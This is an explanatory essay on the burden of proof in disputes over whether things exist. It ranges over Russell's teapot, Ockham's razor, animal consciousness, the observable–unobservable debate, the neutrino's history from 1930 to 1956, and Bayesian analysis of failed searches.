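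Alvin Plantinga, also a philosopher of religion, has developed this idea furthest. He argues that belief in God can be "properly basic", or reasonable without support from other beliefs, as a memory of breakfast is. According to Jonbäck, Plantinga also complains that Scriven holds theism to a standard of evidence that atheism does not have to meet. The obvious worry is that anybody could claim that an absurd belief is properly basic. A child who believes in the Great Pumpkin, which supposedly appears every Halloween, might also say that the belief needs no argument.

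Flew agrees with Hick that a person can reasonably hold a belief that turns out to be badly founded. For example, a general is right to protect his flank when his usually reliable intelligence staff report enemy tanks in a town, even if the tanks have left. Flew also agrees that seeing a thing is better than inferring it. But critics deny that religious experience is a way of perceiving anything, and Flew thinks this gives believers a positive reason for doubt, which they have to answer.

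Caplan, like Hick's believer and the recruit in pain, may have evidence without having an argument. Sapolsky can give Flew's answer and challenge whether introspection detects free choice at all. But he would then have to support that challenge, and couldn't rely on disbelief being the default.

### Simplicity as a ground for denial

McLaughlin's own reason for rejecting the hippogriff was Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity. Jonbäck, following the philosopher Alan Brinton, distinguishes two versions of it. Only the stronger version makes denial the default, because it requires people to assert that unnecessary things do not exist, while the weaker version only requires them not to assert that such things exist.

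Probability theory supports the weaker version. Let *T* be everything that astronomers have reason to believe about Vega, and let *H* be the claim that the hippogriff lives there. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, so

*P*(*T* and *H*) ≤ *P*(*T*).

An astronomer who leaves out the hippogriff therefore runs no greater risk of error than one who adds it. But "*T* and not-*H*" is also a conjunction, so it cannot be more probable than *T* alone either. The astronomer who says nothing about hippogriffs takes the smallest risk. Deciding between the two longer claims requires knowing how probable *H* is given *T*, and counting entities does not establish that probability.

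The philosopher of science Elliott Sober has objected more generally that simplicity is not in itself a reason to believe a hypothesis. When a simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true, he argues, it is because of background facts about the subject. If two students hand in identical essays, their teacher will rightly suspect a single source, which is a simpler explanation than two independent acts of writing, because students working separately almost never choose the same words. A single disease would also be the simpler explanation for an elderly patient's two symptoms, but a doctor has less reason to look for one because old people often have several diseases.

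McLaughlin defended the razor on pragmatic grounds. It is certainly convenient to ignore hippogriffs, but as Jonbäck replies, convenience is no sign of truth.

### The low probability of arbitrary descriptions

Prior probability is a better ground for denying that the hippogriff exists. Le Poidevin proposes that the more a claim rules out, the lower its prior probability. "There is a blue teapot with a chipped spout on the third shelf" can be true in far fewer ways than "There is a teapot in that house." McLaughlin's speaker picked the number of heads, the planet and the star for no reason, and countless other descriptions would have served as well. Someone can therefore deny that the animal exists without searching for it, even though Morris's condition is not met.

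In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Paul Draper applies this reasoning to God in what he calls the "low priors argument". A hypothesis keeps its prior probability if the evidence about it is ambiguous or absent. Suppose the prior is one in a thousand, and all the evidence is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability is still one in a thousand. If theism starts out very improbable, an agnostic who finds the evidence evenly balanced should conclude that theism is very probably false.

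This argument supports denial, but only of things that someone describes in detail. Each ticket in a raffle of a million has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, yet one of them will win. Similarly, each detailed description of a god may be improbable while the claim that some god exists is not. Jonbäck notes that the atheist has to deny every one of these gods.

Le Poidevin compares atheism with a very unspecific theism, the view that some being is the ultimate cause of the universe and the source of love and morality. He thinks that this claim and its denial are equally unspecific and so equally probable. The inference to equal probability is doubtful, because there is no agreed way to count the possibilities that each claim rules out. Still, his comparison shows that the low-prior argument depends on which existence claim is in dispute. For example, the claim that some choices are not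 fixed by earlier causes is much less detailed than the one about the hippogriff.

The teapot's low prior comes mainly from the lack of a likely way for a teapot to get into orbit around the Sun, not from the claim's detail. A teapot-sized rock orbiting between the Earth and Mars would also be too small for telescopes, and nobody has seen one, but any astronomer would accept that one exists, because rocks of that size fall to Earth as meteorites. Teapots are made on Earth, and one could reach such an orbit only on a rocket. When Russell wrote in 1952, nobody had put anything into orbit. Engineers have since launched many spacecraft, but they know what they load and have little reason to load a teapot.

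Background knowledge of this kind can change. In 2018 SpaceX launched a sports car into an elliptical orbit around the Sun that reaches beyond Mars. If Russell had written about a car instead of a teapot, his readers would have been right to find the claim absurd, but readers who know about the launch should believe that the car is there.

Anyone who compares another existence claim to the teapot therefore has to show that background knowledge makes that claim improbable too. People know how teapots are made and moved, but they have no comparable knowledge about gods. Sapolsky at least tries to meet this requirement for free will by arguing from everything biologists know about the causes of behaviour, and people can examine that argument.

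### The costs of error

People also defend a default by pointing to the harm a mistake would do. Flew treats the presumption of innocence as a policy, which is rational or irrational only relative to someone's aims. He says that presuming guilt is the rational policy for anyone who cares more about convicting every guilty person than about sparing every innocent one. He attributes this preference to ruling Leninist parties and condemns it, but does not call it irrational given what they value.

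The consequences of being wrong can also favour belief. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should wager on God because they could gain heaven and avoid hell. Flew objects that infinitely many possible religions make similar promises and threats, and that total ignorance gives nobody a reason to bet on any particular one. He also points out that Pascal gives people a motive for believing but no grounds for thinking the belief true. Russell makes the same complaint about people who recommend religion because it improves behaviour. He says that belief in Father Christmas is useful in the nursery, but that adults do not take this as proof that Father Christmas is real.

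A default against existence may guide what people announce without determining what they believe. Scientists who would face serious consequences for a false announcement may keep quiet about a discovery and still think it fairly probable.

### Whether scientists should assume that all animals are conscious

Scientists studying animals are now arguing about whether to assume by default that animals are conscious, meaning capable of subjective experience such as seeing colours or feeling pain. Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, explains that researchers have traditionally assumed an animal is not conscious until sufficient evidence shows otherwise, partly because they would rather miss a conscious animal than wrongly call an animal conscious. In 2024 the philosopher Kristin Andrews proposed that researchers instead assume all animals are conscious and study how animals'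 experiences differ.

Andrews criticises the search for "markers", traits or behaviours that scientists take as signs of consciousness. *All animals are conscious in their own way* (Kaufmann, 2024) sets out the argument. Scientists begin with everyday signs, such as emotional expression, and add others as research goes on, including features of the nervous system. As the list grows, more species qualify, perhaps even the roundworm *C. elegans* and the tiny freshwater animal *Hydra*. Andrews thinks this gives an illusion of progress, because the method can raise confidence that an animal is conscious but never lower it.

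She also expects her default to produce better research. According to the website Closer to Truth, she warns that scientists who study only primates or other mammals may be "overlooking the key piece to the consciousness puzzle", and recommends studying bees, octopuses and worms. Data from many species might lead to a secure theory of consciousness, which scientists could use to check the original assumption. In a blog post, *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, she writes that some species may turn out not to be conscious, but that nobody can conclude this "until we ask the question".

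Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, object that her assumption would cover even Placozoa, flat sea creatures about a millimetre across with no nerve cells. They call this an assumption that "few would want to make". They prefer to develop tests on ordinary adult humans, whose consciousness hardly anyone disputes, and extend those tests step by step to other populations. Kaufmann worries instead that presuming consciousness everywhere may make it harder to see how it varies between species.

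The objection about Placozoa is strong if Andrews is telling scientists what to believe and weaker if she is telling them how to do research. Sebo distinguishes an "actual hypothesis", which the evidence best supports, from a "working hypothesis", which would do most to advance research in a given setting. He agrees with Andrews that asking how animals are conscious can be fruitful, but thinks that scientists who want to reflect the evidence should give sponges a lower probability of being conscious than animals more like humans. For many animals he suggests a prior somewhere in the middle, such as 25, 50 or 75 per cent, or a range from 10 to 90 per cent.

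It is also unclear what would overturn Andrews's default. *Can a marker approach exclude?* discusses some researchers who believe that a marker's absence shows nothing. If they are right, failing to find markers in Placozoa would not be evidence against Placozoa being conscious. Her complaint that markers cannot lower anyone's confidence is therefore a problem for her own default too, at least until she has the theory she hopes for.

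The neurobiologist Yoram Gutfreund doubts that any experiment could settle whether animals are conscious. In *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (2024), he discusses a study in which monkeys had to look at a target on one side of a screen, just after a square flashed on the opposite side. When the square stayed for 400 milliseconds, the monkeys learned to look away from it and found the target faster. When it lasted 17 milliseconds, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. People behave the same way, and report seeing the long flash but not the short one. The experimenters inferred that the monkeys were conscious of the long flash. Gutfreund replies that this assumes what they needed to show, that an animal that responds like a human also has experiences like a human's.

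If Gutfreund is right, no experiment could overturn either default, and both would be what Flew calls assumptions, so Gutfreund recommends agnosticism. He may be asking too much, since evidence can make a hypothesis more probable without ruling out every rival. But his objection applies equally to scientists who start from disbelief.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch avoids much of this difficulty by asking how people should act. In Sebo's summary, Birch holds that people should reduce the risks to an animal's welfare when it has a realistic chance of being conscious. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Andrews helped to initiate, uses a similar standard. According to York University, the signatories find "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious awareness in reptiles, amphibians, fish and some invertebrates. Birch observes in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*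 (2025) that scientists dispute such ideas less than they once did, and that pet owners never seriously doubted them, even about tarantulas.

A precautionary default of this sort is based on the harm that errors would cause, so it can justify protecting crabs even if no one has shown that they feel anything. Sebo multiplies the chance that a being is conscious by how much it could suffer. If ants have a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, and could suffer 10 per cent as much as humans if they were, then the worst apparent ant pain should count for about 1 per cent of the worst human pain. He adds that with AI systems the harm may instead come from wrongly thinking them conscious, because people might then grant them political rights and lose power to them.

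Other critics object to choosing defaults by habit. Bausman and Halina argue in *Not null enough* (2018) that researchers are not justified in calling the simplest hypothesis the "null" and accepting it until somebody refutes it. In *Experiment and Animal Minds* (2015), Mikhalevich would keep a default but make it whichever hypothesis has the best evidence. Mike Dacey, in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, argues against having any default model.

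Dacey's proposal is the best of these for deciding what to believe, because a scientist who states a prior and revises it as results come in no longer needs a default. Researchers still need working hypotheses, though, and Sebo warns that these can influence belief. Someone who spends years exploring the idea that every living thing is conscious may come to find it more plausible just because it is familiar.

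## Deciding what counts as observing the thing

A scientist needs observations to revise a prior probability, but people who disagree about whether something exists often also disagree about whether anyone has observed it. Caplan says he observes his own free choices. A critic who answers that nobody has ever observed a free choice could mean that nobody has seen one, that nobody could see one, that no instrument has registered one, or that nothing anyone has seen is evidence of one.

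A thing is observed if somebody has perceived it. It is observable if a person in the right place could perceive it with unaided senses, even if nobody ever does, and unobservable otherwise. It is detectable if its presence would make some instrument respond, and inferable if what people have observed is good evidence for it. A living *Tyrannosaurus* was observable, because anyone standing nearby would have seen it. Nobody has observed one, but palaeontologists infer from bones that the animal lived. X-rays are unobservable, but photographic film detects them. A detectable thing may go undetected for decades. *Technology-Mediated Observation*, an essay on scientific instruments, listed the Higgs boson among particles that were still purely speculative. Physicists at CERN detected it in 2012.

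### Van Fraassen's line

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks the boundary between observable and unobservable things matters most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he counts a thing as observable if people would, in some circumstances, observe it if it were present. He means people as they are now, without instruments. Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut could see them from close up, but a blood platelet isn't, because nobody can shrink to its size and look at it.

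Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, uses a device built by the physicist Arthur Zajonc to show that light itself is unobservable. A lamp shines into a box without lighting the walls or anything inside. Anyone who looks in sees only blackness until a lever moves an object into the beam, and then the object is bright. People see lit objects and posit light to explain what they see. Aristotle explained the same appearances without treating light as a thing. He thought that a fire or the sun makes the air transparent.

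Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism holds that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning that whatever they say about observable things is true. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. A physicist can therefore accept the theory of electrons, and use it to design experiments and answer students' questions, without believing that electrons exist. Believing that a theory is empirically adequate already goes beyond the evidence, since nobody will ever make all the possible measurements, but believing that it is true goes further. Van Fraassen sees no reason why someone who takes the smaller risk of being wrong must also take the larger one.

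Van Fraassen's claim is about what science aims at. He does not think it is irrational to believe in electrons, and his view does not support the claim that there are none. In Walton and Macagno's terms, a physicist who merely withholds belief in electrons is in a dissent, but one who denies that they exist has a thesis to prove.

### Microscopes

Grover Maxwell attacked the boundary between the observable and the unobservable almost twenty years before van Fraassen defended it. In *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), he imagines a scientist called Jones who lives before the invention of the microscope and suggests that creatures too small to see, which he calls "crobes", spread disease. Jones's methods of disinfection cut the death rate by 40 per cent in ten years, but philosophers object that crobes are unobservable in principle and treat them as a convenient fiction.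 After the microscope is invented, Jones sees his crobes.

Maxwell argues that the series from looking through a windowpane to looking through a powerful microscope is continuous, with spectacles, binoculars and weak microscopes in between, so any line across it is partly arbitrary. It would be odd to say that a person looking through a closed window only infers that it is raining, and has to open the window to observe the rain. Molecules form a similar series, from hydrogen, which nobody can see, to a diamond, a single molecule that people can hold. Maxwell concludes that the line between observable and unobservable has nothing to do with what exists.

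Van Fraassen agrees that "observable" is vague, but thinks a vague word can still have clear cases. He also denies that Maxwell's examples form a single series. A person can open the window, or walk up to what the binoculars showed, but nobody can see a platelet without an instrument. Paul Churchland replied that this difference depends on an accident of human biology. People can change where they are but not how big they are, and he could not see why that should decide what they believe. Van Fraassen answered that experience is the only legitimate source of information about the world, so its limits should affect people's opinions. That is a good reason to care about what people have experienced, but a weaker reason to care about what they would have experienced somewhere they have never been.

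Hacking draws a different argument from laboratory work in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. Biologists who looked at blood platelets through an electron microscope saw small dots, which might have been artefacts, meaning that the instrument had produced them. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat banned microscopes from his laboratory because their images were so blurred, and as late as the 1860s biologists argued over globules that turned out to be artefacts. Hacking's teacher Richard Skaer expected the platelet dots to be artefacts as well. He put slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with an electron microscope, then with a fluorescence microscope, which forms an image by an unrelated physical process. The same dots appeared in the same arrangement in the same squares, and within five minutes of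 looking at the pictures Skaer knew that the dots were not artefacts.

Suppose each of three kinds of microscope has a one-in-ten chance of producing a given false pattern. If the causes of error are independent, the chance that all three produce it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three use the same stain and the stain causes the pattern, the chance is still one in ten. Hacking's argument from agreement therefore depends on instruments that work in different ways, and even a hundred microscopes of the same make would add little support.

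Hacking also argues from how the grid is made. Manufacturers draw it in ink at a large size, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Many kinds of microscope then show the letters from the original drawing, so Hacking thinks nobody can seriously doubt that the tiny disc has the shape of a lettered grid.

Van Fraassen replies that saying "we made the grid that way" assumes that the shrinking worked, which is the point at issue. He also says that Hacking's argument from the agreement between microscopes relies on an unstated premise, that persistent similarities must have a true explanation, and he rejects that premise. He compares a microscope image with a tree's reflection in water. People can look at both the tree and its reflection and check that they line up as they should, but with a microscope they can only suppose that an object lines up with the image. They may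 therefore remain agnostic, saying only that the image is as it would be if the object were real.

But Hacking needs only the claim that the pictures would probably have differed if the dots were artefacts, not the stronger premise that every similarity has an explanation. The weaker claim is enough to defeat the rival that Skaer took seriously. It does not defeat the hypothesis that everything looks exactly as if there were dots, because that hypothesis makes the pictures equally probable. No evidence could defeat that hypothesis, and someone could propose the same thing about dinosaurs, that the bones look exactly as if there had been dinosaurs. Van Fraassen's agnosticism about the dots thus depends on their being too small to see, and the evidence for them may be as good as the evidence for many visible things. In *Grounded Empiricism*, Votsis (2025) notes that van Fraassen later allowed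 that more things may be observable than he had first thought.

### Observing the centre of the Sun

Dudley Shapere's account of observation relies less on the senses than Maxwell's or Hacking's. In *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982), he separates observation from perception by studying how physicists detect neutrinos from the Sun. A neutrino is a particle with no electric charge that hardly ever interacts with matter. On his definition, people directly observe a thing if a suitable receptor receives information from the thing without interference. The receptor need not be an eye. In the experiment he studied, it was a large underground tank of cleaning fluid, in which a neutrino occasionally turned a chlorine atom into radioactive argon.

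By this definition, physicists observe the Sun's core through neutrinos but not through light. Neutrinos come straight out of the core. The physicist Paul Langacker explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Particle Sleuths* that light from the core bounces around for about 10,000 years before it reaches the Sun's surface, and by then it carries little information about the reactions that produced it.

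Physicists need a great deal of theory to get from a few argon atoms to the centre of the Sun, so an obvious objection is that they are inferring and not observing. Ahmed, in *The Epistemological Status of the Direct and Indirect Observation Distinction*, reports Shapere's answer that a conclusion counts as inferential only if there is a specific reason to doubt it. Ahmed objects that confidence comes in degrees and doesn't depend on how directly the information arrived. An undisturbed signal deserves little trust if the theory for interpreting it is shaky, and one that passes through several well-understood steps may deserve a lot. *Shapere on Observation* criticises Shapere's definition for being absolute when his examples are matters of probability, since a neutrino leaving the Sun is very unlikely to meet anything on its way out but still could.

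Van Fraassen would say that the tank detects neutrinos but that nobody observes them, because "observation is perception". He and Shapere disagree here mainly about the word "observe". The argon atoms provide the same evidence about whether nuclear reactions occur in the Sun's core, whichever word is used.

### Evidence comes from what people have observed

Elliott Sober argues that the strength of evidence depends on what people have observed, not on what is observable. Nobody has seen a live dinosaur or a quark, one of the particles that make up protons. People know about dinosaurs from fossils and about quarks from signals in particle detectors. A witness could have seen a dinosaur, but because none did, that possibility adds nothing to the evidence.

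The likelihood ratio has no term for whether someone standing next to the thing could see it. Russell's teapot is observable in van Fraassen's sense, since an astronaut could see it from close up, but there is no evidence for it. There is overwhelming evidence for neutrinos, which are unobservable in that sense.

Some critics have asked van Fraassen why, if he wants to be cautious, he doesn't limit science to what people have observed. He and Bradley Monton replied that scientists would then have no scientific reason to do an experiment that produces something new. In *A Modest Defense of Manifestationalism*, Asay and Bordner defend the view that science aims only at truth about what people have observed. Sober's point holds whichever side is right about the aim of science. A palaeontologist may want the truth about every dinosaur that ever lived, but has only the traces people have found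 as evidence.

Someone who believes in an unobservable thing still has to give evidence for it, and someone who denies it cannot win just by pointing out that nobody has seen it. The believer has to name something that people have observed and that is more probable if the thing exists. Jones, for example, could not see his crobes, but he could show that fewer people died when others followed his advice. The denier then has to explain that observation at least as well without the thing, or name an effect that people should have observed if the thing existed but did not. If the thing would make no difference to anything anyone has observed, both sides are left with their prior probabilities.

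### The neutrino from 1930 to 1956

Physicists argued for a quarter of a century about whether neutrinos exist, and the burden of proof shifted several times. The dispute began with beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron and becomes the nucleus of another element. If nothing else comes out, the laws of conservation of energy and momentum require the electron to carry the same energy every time. Los Alamos Science's *Detecting the Poltergeist* (1997) recounts that in 1914 James Chadwick showed that the electrons instead had every energy up to a maximum. When an electron had less than the maximum, some energy seemed to have vanished.

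The electrons might have lost the missing energy to their surroundings on the way out. Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this in the 1920s by measuring the heat that the decays produced, which would have included any energy lost inside the apparatus. According to *Neutrinos*, a review of the subject, the average per decay was only about a third of the energy available. Everyone then had something to explain, because the measurements meant that either energy was not conserved or something besides an electron came out.

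Niels Bohr suggested that in such processes energy might be conserved only on average. In a December 1930 letter to colleagues, Wolfgang Pauli instead proposed that a second particle comes out with the electron and carries the rest of the energy. It would have no charge and at most a hundredth of the proton's mass. He called the idea a "desperate remedy" and admitted that it was unlikely from the outset, because such particles "would probably have long ago been seen". He did not feel sure enough to publish, and asked the experimenters whether they could test for the particle.

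Pauli was right to think that he owed an argument, since he had proposed a new kind of particle to save the law of conservation of energy. But Bohr owed one too, because he was giving up a law that had held everywhere else. The *Proceedings "Neutrino Astrophysics"* reprint a letter in which Pauli told the physicist Oskar Klein why he would keep the law. Energy seemed to him much like electric charge, which physicists knew was conserved in beta decay, and if energy were not conserved, something very odd would have to happen to weight as well. He added that these reasons were not compelling.

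Pauli's worry that someone would have seen the particle depended on his guess that it would penetrate matter about ten times as well as a gamma ray. *Nobel Leptons* notes that this was a great underestimate. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a neutrino would usually travel an astronomical distance through matter before interacting. The experiments of the time therefore had almost no chance of finding one, so their failure barely counted against the neutrino's existence.

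In the same year Enrico Fermi, who had named the neutrino, published a mathematical theory of beta decay. It correctly predicted how the electrons' energies are distributed and how a nucleus's lifetime depends on the energy released. Pauli's particle also explained why the electrons have a maximum energy, which they reach when the neutrino carries away almost none. If energy were conserved only on average, there would be no obvious reason for that limit. Physicists who preferred to give up energy conservation now had to explain these results another way. Bohr did not try, and in a passage quoted in *Neutrinos and the Standard Model*, he wrote that the "suggestive agreement" between experiment and Fermi's theory had largely removed the grounds for serious doubt about conservation.

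At this point physicists could infer that neutrinos existed, but nobody had detected one. They had measured only the nuclei and electrons that a neutrino was supposed to have left behind. Bethe and Robert Bacher wrote in 1936 that detecting free neutrinos seemed "practically impossible", but they named one reaction that neutrinos must cause. This was the reverse of beta decay, in which a nucleus captures a neutrino and emits an electron or its positively charged counterpart, a positron.

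Some physicists still withheld belief. The astronomer Arthur Eddington said in lectures that he was "not much impressed by the neutrino theory". Orzel (2013) explains in *Eddington, Neutrinos, and the Changing of Meaning by Context* that Eddington also declined to bet against the experimenters, because he suspected they might be clever enough to make neutrinos, much as a sculptor "finds" a head in a block of marble. About ten years later, H. R. Crane wrote that not everyone would say they believed in the neutrino, but that hardly any physicist did without it as an aid in thinking about beta decay. The physicist Kruse, who worked on the experiment that finally detected neutrinos, quotes the remark in a lecture. Crane's colleagues had accepted the neutrino in van Fraassen's sense, decades before he described that attitude. They did not have to argue against neutrinos, because they had not denied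 that neutrinos existed.

Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan, at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, set out to detect the reaction. They first planned to drop a detector down a shaft beside an exploding nuclear bomb, which would release an enormous number of neutrinos at once, but chose a nuclear reactor instead. Their first attempt, at Hanford in Washington State in 1953, gave a hint of a signal. According to Kruse, physicists generally dismissed it because there were few data and too much background noise. They were justified in doing so because, although many of them already thought neutrinos probable, a claim to have detected them needed data that could support it.

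Their experiment at the Savannah River reactor in South Carolina in 1956 did support it. When an antineutrino, the neutrino's antimatter counterpart, strikes a proton in a tank of water, it produces a positron and a neutron. The positron meets an electron, and the two turn into a pair of gamma rays. A few microseconds later, a cadmium nucleus in the water absorbs the neutron and emits more gamma rays. Few other processes produce this sequence of two flashes. The American Physical Society's *Savannah River Site* says the experimenters counted one to three such events an hour and ran the detector for 1,371 hours, some of them with the reactor off. They telegraphed Pauli that the reaction was about as probable as theory predicted. They gave the expected cross section, the effective area of a proton as a target, as 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ square centimetres.

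Los Alamos National Laboratory treats the drop in the count when the reactor was off as proof that neutrinos exist. By itself, the drop only rules out cosmic rays and faulty electronics as the main source of the flashes, because reactors also give off neutrons and gamma rays. The delay between the flashes and the match with the predicted rate make other radiation from the reactor an unlikely source. Anyone who still doubted neutrinos now had to name something else that came from the reactor and produced both flashes at the rate Fermi's theory predicted. Neutrinos were as unobservable in 1956 as in 1930, so the burden of proof had shifted only because of physicists' measurements.

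### What makes an observation objective

People who ask for an "objective" observation usually want one that others can repeat, made with instruments that people can check against each other. In this sense, something is objectively observable if anyone with the right training and equipment would get the same result, whether or not the thing is visible. Neutrinos qualify, though van Fraassen would prefer to call them detectable.

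Repeating an observation shows that it does not depend on one person's state of mind, but not that people have described it correctly. Van Fraassen's example is the rainbow, which he calls a "public hallucination". Everyone nearby sees it and cameras record it, always at an angle of 42 degrees, yet there is no coloured arch in the sky. Two people standing apart can discover this by comparing where they see the arch. Each sees it against a different part of the cloud, which would not happen if it were an object.

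Scientists can check instruments against each other without starting from a perfect one. Ahmed describes how they came to trust the thermoscope, an early device that showed differences in warmth but had no numerical scale. At first they relied on it because it agreed with their sense of touch. Later they used it to correct touch, which can mislead, since the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one.

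Ahmed also describes passing someone in a corridor while working late, then finding himself alone in the lift and wondering the next day whether he had imagined it. He says the best way to find out would be to check the security footage. Without a camera, his memory would still be some evidence. People rarely hallucinate strangers in corridors, so somebody was fairly probably there, even though nobody can repeat the observation.

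Some reports are private in a stronger sense, because nobody else could have had the experience. Maxwell imagines a person born able to see ultraviolet light. Others could test this person by switching an ultraviolet lamp on and off behind a screen in random order. Suppose the person says "on" in 95 per cent of the trials when the lamp is on and in 5 per cent of those when it is off. Each report of "on" then has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19, in favour of the lamp's being on, which makes it good evidence even for people who cannot see ultraviolet light.

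Van Fraassen considered what a scientific community should do about new members who report things the others cannot see. He was replying to *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, which argues that his view gives scientists no reason to extend what people can observe. If instruments can duplicate the newcomers' reports, the newcomers pose no new threat to an accepted theory. If instruments cannot, and the reports conflict with the theory, the others may reasonably decline to treat the reports as observations. This seems right as a rule about what the others must accept, but it does not oblige the newcomers to doubt what they see, since they, like the recruit in pain, may have evidence they cannot show.

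Reports of pain are easier to check than they seem because they vary with causes that others can control. People report pain when something injures them and usually stop when a doctor gives them an anaesthetic. Nobody knows how to switch free will on and off in this way, so people who offer introspective reports of free choice need to give some other reason to rely on those reports.

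## Calculating what a failed search shows

Early failures to detect the neutrino barely counted against it. People who believe in something undetected often go further and invoke the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, cites the astronomer Carl Sagan on intelligent life elsewhere and the US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld on weapons in Iraq. Taken literally, the slogan is false whenever a search was more likely to turn up evidence if the thing existed than if it didn't. But a failed search may be such weak evidence that people can safely ignore it.

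### Why a failed search counts at all

Let *H* be the hypothesis that a thing exists or has been present, and *E* the event that a search finds it or some sign of it. In one of Stephens's examples, *H* is that a bear has visited a cabin in the snow, and *E* is finding its tracks. Before going out to look, the owner of the cabin can write

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*H* | *E*) + *P*(not-*E*) × *P*(*H* | not-*E*),

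where *P*(*H* | *E*) is the probability that a bear came, given that the owner finds tracks. The prior probability is an average of the two probabilities the owner might end up with, weighted by how likely each result is. If one of them is above the average, the other must be below it. So if finding tracks would make a bear more probable, finding none has to make it less probable.

Suppose the owner puts the probability of a bear at 0.3 and the probability of finding tracks at 0.2, and would raise the probability of a bear to 0.9 after finding tracks. The first term is then 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, which leaves 0.3 − 0.18, or 0.12, for the second. The probability of finding no tracks is 0.8, so the probability of a bear given no tracks is 0.12/0.8, or 0.15.

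*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Read the Sequences) applies this result to testimony from February 1942. When somebody pointed out to the Californian politician Earl Warren that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, he called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because he thought the saboteurs were biding their time. Presumably he would have taken actual sabotage as a sign of a plot too, but the two attitudes are inconsistent. He could reasonably treat the absence of sabotage as evidence of an organised plot only if he thought sabotage less likely with a plot than without one, in which case actual sabotage should have made him less inclined to believe in a plot.

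Stephens states the conditions for the result. The searcher must not already be certain that the thing exists, because no evidence can lower a probability of 1. Someone must also have looked, since a cabin owner who stays in bed sees no tracks whether or not a bear came. Finally, the searcher must take into account everything else they know. If a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, clean snow is equally probable with or without a bear, so it is not evidence either way.

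The slogan would be right if it were about proof, and it is a fair warning about medical trials, because a trial that finds no difference between a drug and a placebo may have been too small to detect one.

### How much a failed search counts

Two numbers determine the weight of a search. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that the search would find the thing if it existed. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that it would seem to find the thing if it did not exist. A search therefore fails with probability 1 − *d* if the thing exists and 1 − *f* if it doesn't, which gives two likelihood ratios:

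a failed search favours absence by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*);

a find favours existence by *d*/*f*.

Multiplying the prior odds of absence by the ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose the prior probability that the thing exists is 0.5, so the odds are even, and there are no false alarms. If *d* is 0.9, a failed search favours absence by 1/0.1, or 10 to 1, and the probability that the thing exists falls to 1/11, about 0.09. If *d* is 0.01, the ratio is only 1/0.99, and the probability falls to about 0.497. Both searchers can truthfully report that they found nothing, but only the first has given anyone much reason to change their mind. Someone who argues from a failed search therefore needs to give an estimate of *d*.

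Now let *d* be 0.01 and *f* be 0.0001. A find counts 100 to 1 in favour of existence and raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.99. A failure counts about 1.01 to 1 against and lowers the same 0.5 to about 0.4975. The averaging formula requires the rise to be much larger than the fall, because the chance of a find is only about 0.005 and the two changes must cancel when weighted by their chances.

If *d* is greater than *f*, a find counts for more than a failure exactly when *d* + *f* is less than 1. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, reach an equivalent condition for drug tests, starting from a prior of 0.5, and note that clinical and psychological tests often meet it. The condition would fail for a nervous guard dog that barked at 90 per cent of strangers and also on 45 per cent of nights when there was no stranger. Its bark would count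 2 to 1 for a stranger, and its silence would count 5.5 to 1 against. In a story that Stephens mentions, Sherlock Holmes infers from a dog's silence that the culprit was someone the dog knew.

### Searching again with the same net

Several weak searches can together provide almost as much evidence as one strong search. Suppose ten searches each have a detection probability of 0.2 and no false alarms, and their chances of failing are independent if the thing exists. The chance that all ten miss it if it exists is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. If the probability that it exists was 0.5 before the searches, ten failures lower it to 0.107/1.107, or about 0.10. A single failed search with a *d* of 0.9 would lower it to about 0.09.

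Independence is a strong assumption, because searchers often use the same kind of instrument. Suppose that if the thing exists, there is a 0.3 chance that none of the instruments can detect it. Otherwise each search has the same 0.2 chance of success as before. However many searches fail, the probability of all those failures, given that the thing exists, stays above 0.3, so the probability that it exists stays above 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23.

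| Failed searches | Probability that the thing exists if no instrument is blind | The same with a 0.3 chance that all are blind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 50 | below 0.0001 | 0.23 |

After ten failures, a believer can fairly say that if the thing exists, the instruments probably can't detect it, since the probability of that has risen from 0.3 to 0.8. But the failures have also lowered the probability that the thing exists, so the believer can't return to the original 0.5. Fifty more searches of the old kind would hardly change the probability that it exists. To get that probability below 0.23, searchers need a different kind of instrument. One search with a 0.5 chance of finding the thing even if the old instruments can't detect it would lower the probability to 0.13 or less.

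In a 2009 article on the slogan, Elliott Sober borrows the astronomer Eddington's example of a search that could not have found what it was looking for. Suppose either all the fish in a lake are more than ten inches long, or only half of them are. A net brings up ten fish, all longer than ten inches. If the net could have caught fish of any size, this result is certain on the first hypothesis and has a probability of 1 in 1,024 on the second, so it is strong evidence for the first. But if every fish of ten inches or less could escape through the holes, the catch would look the same on both hypotheses, assuming the net fills up either way. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, no matter how many hauls were made.

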